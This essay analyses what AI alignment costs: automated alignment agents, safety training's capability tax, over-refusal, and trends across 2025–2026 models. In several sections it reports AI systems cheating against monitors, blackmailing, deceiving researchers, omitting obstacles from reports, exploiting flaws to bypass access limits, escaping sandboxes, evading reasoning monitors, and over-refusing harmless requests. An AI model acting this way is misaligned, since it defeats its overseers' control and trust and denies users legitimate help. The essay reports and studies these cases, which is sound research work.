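For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

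The conditions favored the agents. They could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero after the capability check, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

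An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the company paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, and 150 half-hour training runs would add 75 GPU-hours, perhaps a few hundred dollars. One human proposal, at eight hours of work, would cost $1,200. A complete automated search therefore cost about as much as a single untested human idea, and on average the agents overtook the best human idea after about $130 of spending. These figures exclude the labor of choosing and validating the benchmarks and building the system in which the agents worked.

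The researchers also tried the method on a model close to release. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and could change only the training data. It tested more than 50 datasets. The early version trained on the best dataset, which contained around 2,400 examples, scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

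Chen and colleagues note that this is two to three orders of magnitude less data than Tülu 3's 300,000 preference pairs or Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons. The attribution problem makes the difference look larger than it is, because most of the older data taught helpfulness. If about a tenth of Llama 2's comparisons concerned safety, as in Meta's experiment, the ratio for Llama 2 falls from nearly 600 to about 60. The early version of Opus had also received some supervised training on alignment data, and Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that produced the final score. The result suggests that correcting ten known failures takes little data once somebody can measure them.

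Supervising the agents also takes resources. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the 39 methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

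A benchmark makes it easy to reject a bad method, but much alignment research has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such research depends on judgements that are hard for people to check, and that automated work could contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor their supervisors notice, even if no agent attempts sabotage. The developer would then have spent very little on alignment, but the model would not be aligned.

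The low cost also depends on short experiments. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days, and they did not test whether their improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning. If each attempt took two days to train and test, five agents would need 60 days to make 150 attempts, and running the experiments would account for most of the expense.

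## What alignment costs in capability

The performance tax is the capability that a model loses through alignment. Researchers measure it by giving the same tests to an aligned model and an unaligned one and subtracting the aligned model's score from the other. Choosing the unaligned model is hard because nobody can observe how the aligned model would have turned out without its alignment training. Researchers have to use another model instead, and their choice can determine whether the tax is positive or negative.

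### The choice of baseline

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested one model at several stages of its training. It began as a Qwen chat model with 32 billion parameters, which Muennighoff and colleagues had trained on worked solutions to make a reasoning model, s1.1-32B. Huang and colleagues then trained it to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. Every reply in DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, has a short, fixed passage of reasoning and then a refusal, while the replies in SafeChain contain long reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science.

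| Stage | Accuracy | Difference from chat model | Difference from reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 40.8% | – | −22.6 |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | +22.6 | – |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3% | +15.5 | −7.1 |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | −8.3 | −30.9 |

After SafeChain, the model scores 15.5 points higher than the chat model it came from and 7.1 points lower than the reasoning model. The reasoning model is the right baseline for measuring the effect of safety training, because the two differ only in that training. *SAVeR²* (2026) likewise defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the same model before safety training. It counts a gain in performance as zero tax rather than a negative tax.

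Outsiders rarely have access to the version of a commercial model from just before safety training. Many studies use the raw base model instead, which attributes all the effects of post-training to alignment. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, reject this baseline because base models often cannot hold a coherent conversation. A model trained only to be helpful would be a better baseline, but developers keep such models private, and outsiders can't be sure that they are free of safety training. The remaining options are to edit a finished model to remove its refusals, or to train two copies that differ only in their safety data.

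### Early results on chat models

The first measurements used raw language models as the baseline. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried to make models helpful, honest and harmless with a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations. They tested seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. On a programming test, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues suspect that the prompt confused the small models. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered the scores of models of every size.

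Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Small models scored lower on average than their raw versions across seven tests, mostly of knowledge or common sense, a loss the researchers call a "severe" tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their raw versions when the prompt contained only the question, and equally well when it also contained worked examples.

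Worked examples in a prompt show a base model what sort of answer the test requires. If RLHF gives no advantage once the base model has seen them, then the gain on prompts without examples probably came from understanding the request better, with little new knowledge added. Bai and colleagues offer much the same explanation for why RLHF on ordinary conversations made models better at programming.

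They conclude that RLHF does not compromise the capabilities of large models, and warn that studying only small models could have led to the opposite conclusion. They expect larger models to lose less capability because larger models learn more efficiently from fine-tuning and forget less.

Size is probably not the whole explanation, though. GPT-3 was more than three times as large as Bai's largest model, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made it worse at several standard tests, including answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. Bai's large models had improved on HellaSwag.

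Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the losses by mixing text from pretraining into the reinforcement learning. In simplified form, training then maximises

reward + γ × (log-probability of pretraining text)

where γ sets how much weight the old data receives. The contractors liked the resulting model's answers just as much. The training that caused the losses did not aim at harmlessness, so these were costs of following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues also argue that such tests don't reflect how people use language models, in which case some of the lost points may not matter to users.

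Averaging is a cheaper repair. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yong Lin and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF caused models to lose abilities, and that merging the models from before and after RLHF reduced the loss. Each parameter of the merged model is a weighted average:

merged = (1 − α) × before + α × after

Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully trained one. A value in between keeps more of the original abilities than the fully trained model does, but usually gives up some of the alignment. Averaging therefore lets a developer choose a compromise without further training.

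### Safety training on reasoning models

Safety training reduced capability much more in reasoning models than it had in large chat models, which again raised the question of how much alignment reduces capability. Reasoning models also needed safety training more. The Qwen chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7 per cent of 1,000 harmful prompts before reasoning training and 60.4 per cent after it. Safety training with DirectRefusal cut that rate to 0.8 per cent, and with SafeChain to 30.8 per cent.

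The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so its development cost was trivial, but the performance tax was substantial. On AIME 2024, the model solved 12 of the 30 problems before DirectRefusal and 4 afterwards. On the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, its accuracy fell from 91.6 to 48.8 per cent. If attempts were independent and someone could recognise a correct answer, the model would need four attempts at each MATH500 problem to regain its old accuracy. Measured as extra inference compute, which is Leike's unit, that is a tax of 300 per cent. OpenAI uses the same unit for its "monitorability tax", which is the extra compute a smaller model uses to match a larger one by reasoning for longer. The smaller model can also be easier to monitor.

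On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, DirectRefusal lowered the scores of two other reasoning models built from the same chat model by about 15 points each. SafeChain lowered the score of one of them, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, by only 1 point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. But it reduced that model's rate of harmful answers only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. The other, Ye and colleagues' LIMO model, lost 8 points after SafeChain, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

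Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards. Their set-up is close to a worst case, however. The safety stage contained no mathematics or science to keep those skills in use, and DirectRefusal trained the model to think very briefly. DeepSeek, by contrast, says it used the final stage of R1's training to improve harmlessness and reasoning together. SafeChain had also reported that its data raised some reasoning scores. Huang and colleagues' experiment shows that careless safety training can badly damage reasoning, but it is weak evidence about how much capability commercial reasoning models lose.

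### Safety data in the model's own words

If the training data cause the damage, better data should reduce it. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that safety examples harm a model's reasoning because another model or a person wrote them, so imitating them means learning an unfamiliar style along with the refusals. Morris and colleagues had suggested something similar when they found that imitation needs far larger updates than reinforcement learning.

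The remedy is to have the model restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words before training on them. When a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions, Xie and colleagues used the original text instead. They tested the method on s1.1-7B, a smaller model related to Huang's, with three safety datasets. Accuracy is the average of four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and the rate of unsafe answers is the average of three safety tests.

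| Safety data | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten | Unsafe answers, original text | Unsafe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 61.7% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal, but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. In every case, a loss of between 9 and 16 points remained. With DirectRefusal, accuracy rose by 30 points, but the share of unsafe answers also rose, from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent. Most of these answers were to disguised requests. The increase is small compared with the gain in accuracy, but a developer with a strict reliability target could not ignore it.

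The measured loss of capability also depends on the baseline. An ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size scored 40.2 per cent on the reasoning tests and gave unsafe answers 17.2 per cent of the time. All three models trained on rewritten data did better on both measures, so a developer who switched from the chat model to one of them would see no loss of capability.

Xie and colleagues also report that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, and that adding more safety data in its original wording moved the model further from its starting point and lowered its accuracy. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore come from examples that aren't needed to teach the model to refuse ordinary harmful requests. Those examples could still help it refuse rare or disguised ones, so a developer cannot simply discard them.

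Other groups change the training procedure instead of the text. One method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Another starts the model's reasoning with a misguided passage and rewards the model for recovering, which also reduces refusals of harmless requests. *SAVeR²* first shows the model examples of reasoning about safety, then uses reinforcement learning on moderately difficult prompts, with rewards that software can verify. Its stated aim is to improve safety without any loss of general capability.

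### Documents added during pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents about well-behaved AIs throughout training also made the model somewhat less capable. After post-training, it averaged 45 per cent on seven common tests, compared with 49 per cent for the model trained on ordinary data. Adding the documents only near the end of training gave 47 per cent.

Some individual scores changed more than the averages. On PIQA, a test of which of two methods would work for an everyday task, the score fell from 66 to 55 per cent when the documents were present throughout. Random guessing would score 50, so the model lost about two thirds of its advantage over chance. On MMLU, the broad exam that Canale also used, the score fell from 53 per cent to 51 with documents throughout and to 47 with late documents. Mathematics scores improved slightly with late documents.

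It is unclear how much of this is a real tax. The researchers did only one full training run per version because pretraining is expensive, so they could not measure how much scores vary by chance. They also note that the web dataset's creators had tuned it for several of these tests, so adding almost any other text might lower the scores. They consider the tax minimal and no reason to avoid the method. Given how much the documents reduced misaligned choices, many developers would probably agree, though a commercial developer might not accept a loss of four points on a much more capable model.

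### Over-refusal and less useful answers

Ordinary tests of mathematics or knowledge can show that training damaged a skill. But they rarely activate what a model has learned about safety, so they can't show that training caused over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a collection of such requests, includes the question "how do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program.

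Models over-refuse because the easiest way to avoid harm is not to answer. Bai and colleagues trained one preference model mainly on helpfulness judgements and another mainly on harmlessness judgements, and each did much worse than chance on the other's data. Training on a mixture of both worked better, especially for larger preference models.

In August 2026, Yoon and colleagues tried to measure the loss in capability on prompts that look dangerous but are safe. They compared four open models, with between 27 and 72 billion parameters, with versions edited to remove their refusals. The edit finds a direction in the model's internal state that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then changes the weights, without further training, so that the model can no longer use that direction. The researchers drew 100 prompts from each of three collections, translated them into five languages,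 and had GPT-5-mini judge which model's answer was more helpful. They call the edited model's win rate the "Safety Cost".

| Model | Edited model's win rate, English | Win rate, mean of five other languages | Edited model's unsafe answers to harmful prompts, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | 30% |
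| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | 79% |

The name is misleading because a win rate of 50 per cent means that neither model is more helpful overall. For Gemma and Qwen2.5, the judge preferred the aligned model in most comparisons, even on prompts chosen to provoke needless refusals. Damage from the editing is a more likely explanation than a negative tax. On ordinary tests in English, the edited models scored between 0.6 and 2.5 points lower than the originals. Yoon and colleagues describe these differences as losses due to alignment, but they subtracted the edited model's score from the aligned model's, so a positive difference means the aligned model scored higher.

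For Llama, the editing seems to have removed only part of the safety training. The edited version still refused 8 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts in English, compared with 7 per cent for the original. Its win rate may be near 50 only because the two versions were still very similar.

The paper's main claim is that alignment reduces capability more for speakers of other languages than for English speakers. The results support this for Gemma and Qwen2.5, show almost no difference for Llama, and suggest the opposite for Qwen3. For Gemma, the gap was 19 points. It shrank to 13 when the researchers compared only answers of similar length, and to 6 on ordinary prompts, so most of the gap depends on the prompt looking sensitive.

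A smaller experiment avoided the damage from editing. The researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the same 60,000 instructions in several languages. They then trained one copy on 20,000 more ordinary instructions and the second on 20,000 safety examples in English. In English, the copy without safety data won 57.9 per cent of comparisons with the second copy, which indicates that the safety data modestly reduced helpfulness. In the four other languages, it won 41.6 per cent on average, so the safety data did not reduce helpfulness there. This study has the cleanest design of those described here, but it covers one small model, and its result also reflects whatever the first copy learned from the extra ordinary instructions.

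Counting refusals misses part of the loss. Refusals explained most of the differences between languages on the hardest of the three collections, but little on the other two. When both models answered and the judge preferred one, it was usually because that model's answer gave more practical detail or covered more of the question. A model can therefore pass a test for over-refusal and still be less helpful on sensitive subjects than it could be.

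### The case for a negative tax

Some researchers think the word "tax" is misleading. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment can make a model more capable, and points out that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model. The post suggests that leading companies all adopted RLHF because they could not compete without it. If other alignment methods had the same effect, nobody would have to persuade developers to use them.

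The post's other main example is OpenAI's o1, which became better at multi-step problems and also scored four times better on a hard test of resistance to jailbreaks. The post credits a training method that rewards each step of the model's reasoning. But Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training more than tripled their model's rate of harmful answers, so better reasoning is not enough by itself to make a model safer. A reasoning model may become safer only if its developer also trains it to reason about safety.

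One reply to the post distinguishes two meanings of "tax". The first is how much less useful alignment work makes AI. The second is how much harder it is to build a safe and very powerful AI than a dangerous one. RLHF could make today's models more useful even if safe superintelligence remained much harder to build than unsafe superintelligence. The authors accept this point.

Another reply is that a gain in capability can still leave a positive tax, because the developer could have spent the money differently. Suppose a million dollars of alignment work raises a model's score by 2 points, while spending it directly on capability would raise the score by 5. The developer ends up 3 points behind a rival who spent the million on capability. The authors answer that some alignment methods may be the cheapest way to improve certain capabilities. Whether this is true of a given method is an empirical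 question that a comparison with a base model cannot settle.

### Following instructions and holding back

The evidence for a negative tax comes mostly from training models to follow instructions. It may not extend to restraint, which means giving up an effective way to reach a goal because the developer or user would not approve of it. Let A be the set of all plans open to an agent, P the plans that its developer permits, and U(x) how far plan x achieves the goal. Since P is part of A,

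max U(x) over P ≤ max U(x) over A

A perfect planner can therefore never achieve more of its goal by limiting itself to permitted plans. It does equally well if the best plan is permitted, and worse otherwise. Learning to follow instructions, however, can make a model much more useful, because it changes which goal the model pursues. A base model that answers a question with more questions, for example, is pursuing the wrong goal from the user's point of view.

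Real models are not perfect planners, so restraint can sometimes help them. A rule against deleting files without permission prevents mistakes as well as sabotage. Restraint can also make a model more useful while lowering its benchmark score, because the benchmark may not measure the real goal. On a poorly designed benchmark, a model that rewrites the tests for its own program will score higher than one that refuses to cheat, but its developer ends up with a program that doesn't work.

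In other cases, whoever set the goal does lose something. A company whose agent respects a constraint may lose business to one whose agent does not, even if everyone else is better off.

The case for a negative tax predicts the improvements in Bai's large models and the contractors' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3. Over-refusal fits the opposing view better, since it is restraint where none is needed. The losses in Huang's experiment fit neither argument well. Nothing in a mathematics test forbids the best solution, so restraint cannot explain why the model failed. The loss looks like a side effect of crude training, a reading supported by how much of it was recovered by rewording the examples. In Young's division of the tax, it probably belongs mostly to the part that developers can reduce.

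The methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found reduced misconduct without clearly lowering capability scores, which is further evidence that side effects are avoidable. But those capability tests, like Huang's, contain no forbidden shortcuts, so they don't measure how much an agent loses by following the rules. Measuring that would require tasks in which misconduct helps the agent reach its goal, and a record of how much of the goal a well-behaved agent gives up. If one task in a thousand can't be completed without breaking a rule, a fully restrained agent loses 0.1 per cent of its tasks. That share would be larger for agents in highly competitive settings, and it could grow as agents become better at finding shortcuts that nobody thought to forbid.

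## Whether the cost has risen or fallen across model generations

Anthropic's newer models no longer blackmail anyone in a test that Claude 4 models often failed. Yet in November 2026 the company postponed training its next model, partly to work on alignment. Aligning each new model can cost more even as known problems become cheaper to fix, because the model, the available methods and the required standard all change together.

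### Three factors

Let T stand for the whole target, meaning the highest acceptable misalignment rate, the situations it covers and the permitted loss of capability. C(B, T, t) is then the lowest cost of getting base model B to meet T with the methods known at date t. If 1 marks the older generation and 2 the newer one, the change in cost is the product of three ratios:

C(B₂, T₂, t₂) / C(B₁, T₁, t₁) = model factor × method factor × target factor

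- model factor = C(B₂, T₁, t₁) / C(B₁, T₁, t₁)
- method factor = C(B₂, T₁, t₂) / C(B₂, T₁, t₁)
- target factor = C(B₂, T₂, t₂) / C(B₂, T₁, t₂)

The model factor is above 1 if the new model is harder to align using the old methods, and below 1 if it is easier. The method factor cannot exceed 1 unless prices rise or people forget a method. The target factor is at least 1 whenever the new target is stricter.

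Suppose a new model is twice as hard to align, better training data cuts the cost 28-fold, and the developer now wants a misalignment rate a hundred times lower. If cost is inversely proportional to the misalignment rate, the developer spends about seven times as much as before (2 × 100 / 28), despite the better data.

How the saving is split between the newer model and the new method depends on which change is counted first. For example, a new method might have a model rewrite its own training data, which only the newer model can do well. Suppose aligning either model with the old method costs $100,000, and aligning the newer model with the new method costs $10,000. If the model changes first, the method accounts for the whole saving. If the method changes first, it accounts for none, because it does not help the older model. Many recent methods rely on capable models to write or check data,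 so this ambiguity affects much of the recent progress.

Developers also publish misalignment rates far more often than the cost of alignment. A lower rate in a new model may mean that alignment has become cheaper, or that the developer spent more on it.

### The same method on different models

Canale's experiments on Qwen2.5 come close to measuring how model size alone affects the cost of alignment, since they kept the method and target fixed while varying the model's size from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models were no harder to correct than smaller ones, and sometimes easier, on truthfulness or on a planted behaviour with a known trigger.

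Li and colleagues' work on model spec midtraining allows a comparison of two model generations of about the same size. The table gives the email agents' misalignment rates for each generation.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

With conversations alone, the rate fell by 29 per cent in the older model and 74 per cent in the newer one. With documents as well, it fell by 93 per cent in the older model and 87 per cent in the newer one. A developer who used only conversations would conclude that the new generation was much easier to align, but the difference is small when both are used. The conversations contained written-out reasoning, which may have suited the newer model better.

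Other methods have carried over between models. OpenAI's training against scheming reduced covert actions about thirtyfold in both o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and the methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found on small models also worked on larger ones. But larger models may be harder to keep aligned, since Ji and colleagues found that they returned faster to their earlier behaviour.

Generations differ in training as well as size, and the first models to receive large amounts of reinforcement learning behaved worse in several respects than their developers wanted. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that o1 often deceived people in tests, that o3 lied a lot, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 had the highest deception rates Anthropic had seen, though the company removed most of the problem before release. In early 2025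 Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, but he later said the memo had not aged well. The model factor was probably above 1 in that period. Models released later that year behaved better even though developers kept expanding reinforcement learning, so the increase was either temporary or smaller than the improvement in methods.

A new model can also make an old method less effective. Developers detect some misconduct by reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that this works less well for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model released in September 2026. Any method that depends on this will then need more work to achieve the same result.

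### Better methods and stricter targets

The evidence consistently shows that alignment methods have become more efficient. Anthropic needed far less data to correct the same model after switching to advice conversations, and OpenAI cut the time to align GPT-3 from nine months to three. AI tools have also made researchers more productive. In an informal poll around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, managers of Anthropic's alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

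Alignment targets have become stricter mainly because people use models differently. Chat data was enough to align earlier Claude models, but it did not stop Claude 4 from resorting to blackmail as an agent. The data still worked as well for chatbots, but models now also had to be aligned for situations in which they could act.

Kutasov and colleagues considered two other explanations for the blackmail: that Anthropic had accidentally rewarded bad conduct, or that capability training had a bad side effect. They rejected both, partly because further reinforcement learning improved the model's behaviour, even in a version given no extra alignment data. But this reinforcement learning trained the model to be harmless, so the result is better evidence against the first explanation than against the second. If capability training does contribute, each new generation could need more correction even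 when the target stays the same.

Targets also grow as testers discover new failures. After its success on blackmail, Anthropic looked for misconduct in other simulated workplaces and found four further kinds. In October 2026 it added examples from its evaluations and its own use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. The company judged that these cases did very little harm, but each adds a kind of situation that a later model has to handle correctly.

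How much stricter the safety target might still need to become is a matter of judgement. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science cited in Transformer, has said that companies would need to make AI "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. If the cost of alignment were inversely proportional to the accepted risk, no plausible improvement in data efficiency would offset a change that large.

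### Successive released models

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, used blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs. Kutasov and colleagues reported a year later that Claude models had not done so at all since Haiku 4.5. The 96 per cent is a maximum for one model, so it is not comparable with Claude Sonnet 4's average of 22 per cent across three honeypots.

The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic pretrained Haiku 4.5 before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the model's pretraining data could not have included discussions of it, but the company then trained the model on similar scenarios. Anthropic did not train later models on those similar scenarios, but their pretraining data may include discussions of the blackmail scenario.

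Automated auditing is a broader test. Leike calls it the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than the Claude 4 models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 did better still two months later. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5, and Google's models had also improved.

Some of this progress could have come from models recognising the audit. Anthropic removed a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and the final model was both less aware and less misaligned. Leike concludes that test recognition played a minor part in the improvement, but says he cannot speak for other companies' models. The series is also short because it starts with Claude 4, the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training.

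The results from later in 2026 are more mixed. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many flags for serious misconduct as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is good in that both models faced the same tasks. But if some flags depend on what a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning, a model that is harder to monitor will also receive fewer of them.

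Anthropic gives an overall rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released on 1 September, raised the rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty, after it had disclosed incidents in which Claude models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The rating stayed at "low" for Opus 5.5 three weeks later. The review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that it was still "low" for that model in November. The rating depends on Anthropic's confidence as well as the model's conduct, so the change does not show that Mythos 5.1 behaved worse than its predecessor.

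Progress also depends on which sense of "aligned" a test measures. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model rarely refused harmless requests. But when it acted as an agent without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. A developer who measured only obedience to users would see an improvement where one who measured refusals of malicious requests would see a decline.

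The evidence from OpenAI's releases after September is also mixed. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that this smaller model was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, to stay within the scope of a task and to disclose problems honestly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to its system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

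Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve and the task becomes harder. To illustrate the first reason, suppose that a model and its successor each misbehave in 2 per cent of tests, but never in a test they recognise. If the older model recognises half of the tests, it misbehaves in 4 per cent of the others. If the successor recognises three quarters, it misbehaves in 8 per cent of the others. Nobody knows what share of the tests either Astra model recognises, so the size of the effect is a guess.

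### Delays in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic postponed several pieces of work. The delays resemble a time-to-deployment tax, but only some of the time was spent on alignment. OpenAI distinguishes alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely, from monitoring, which detects them, and from security, which limits what a model can access.

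| Delay | Length | Main work or stated reason | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release, August | 2 weeks | Hardening research environments, expanding monitoring | Security and monitoring |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Validating safeguards, gathering evidence of alignment | Both |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | 11 days | Repairing isolation, blocking internet access | Security |
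| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Nearly two months until GPT-6.2 | Staying within scope, honest reporting | Alignment |
| Anthropic postpones its next pretraining run, November | At least 6 weeks | Protecting model weights, improving alignment | Both |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the two August delays. While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI trained smaller models and studied their behaviour before committing to the full run. This is an alignment cost in the strict sense, although the company was also checking its safeguards at the time. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

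The September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and move between systems. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

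All of this work was on security, but security can partly replace alignment. A developer needs strong containment mainly because it cannot rely on the model to stay where it should. Containment is also easier to test than alignment, since an agent either gets out or does not. Developers may therefore record some of the cost of imperfect alignment as security spending.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a delay caused by alignment. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a report that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authority and at telling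 users what work it had done.

OpenAI lost nearly two months at most, because it had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October and also used the interval to build a more capable model. It may not have fully solved the problem in that time. Concern about honest reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, and GPT-6.2 was still more likely than GPT-6 to omit obstacles from its reports. OpenAI's stated reasons don't show whether the new model was harder to align or the company had raised its standards after the summer's incidents.

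Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei denied it was a response to any incident and said the company was holding itself to a higher standard. In terms of the split, this is a change in target. The delay comes before pretraining, so it falls outside Leike's time-to-deployment tax, which starts once a pretrained model exists, but it fits Yudkowsky's broader measure of project time. Six weeks would add about 12 per cent to a one-year project. This figure is not directly comparable with Yudkowsky's estimate of at least 50 per cent, which compared a careful project with one that took every shortcut.

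Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that they come from the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models. At $150 an hour, the rate the company paid human researchers when it compared them with automated ones, 100 people working full-time would cost about $30 million a year. Senior engineers probably cost more, and the company also loses whatever the reassigned employees would have added to the model's capability.

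Some of the new costs recur with every use of a model. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added 20 per cent to the inference compute it covered, and later extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use for customers. If half of a model's use involved tools, monitoring at the August rate would add about 10 per cent to its total inference compute. Leike had once suggested that even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive for a commercial model, but OpenAI evidently accepted it.

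### What Leike, Barak and Hubinger expect

Leike wrote in January 2026 that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", because simple additions to the training data have worked well at correcting each new fault. He thinks companies can keep making such corrections as models improve, and that aligned models will do a growing share of the research. The cost of reaching a fixed target should therefore keep falling, except for models whose actions people can no longer follow, because developers could not check the score they were improving. There are already signs of this problem. Anthropic spent much of 2025 studying how to supervise tasks without clear right answers, and Leike says it made little progress.

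In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that alignment is improving, but too slowly for the growing stakes. He lists vulnerability to attack, dishonesty and cheating on tasks as unsolved problems. He wants methods that turn more compute into better alignment, and expects that developing them will take many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea.

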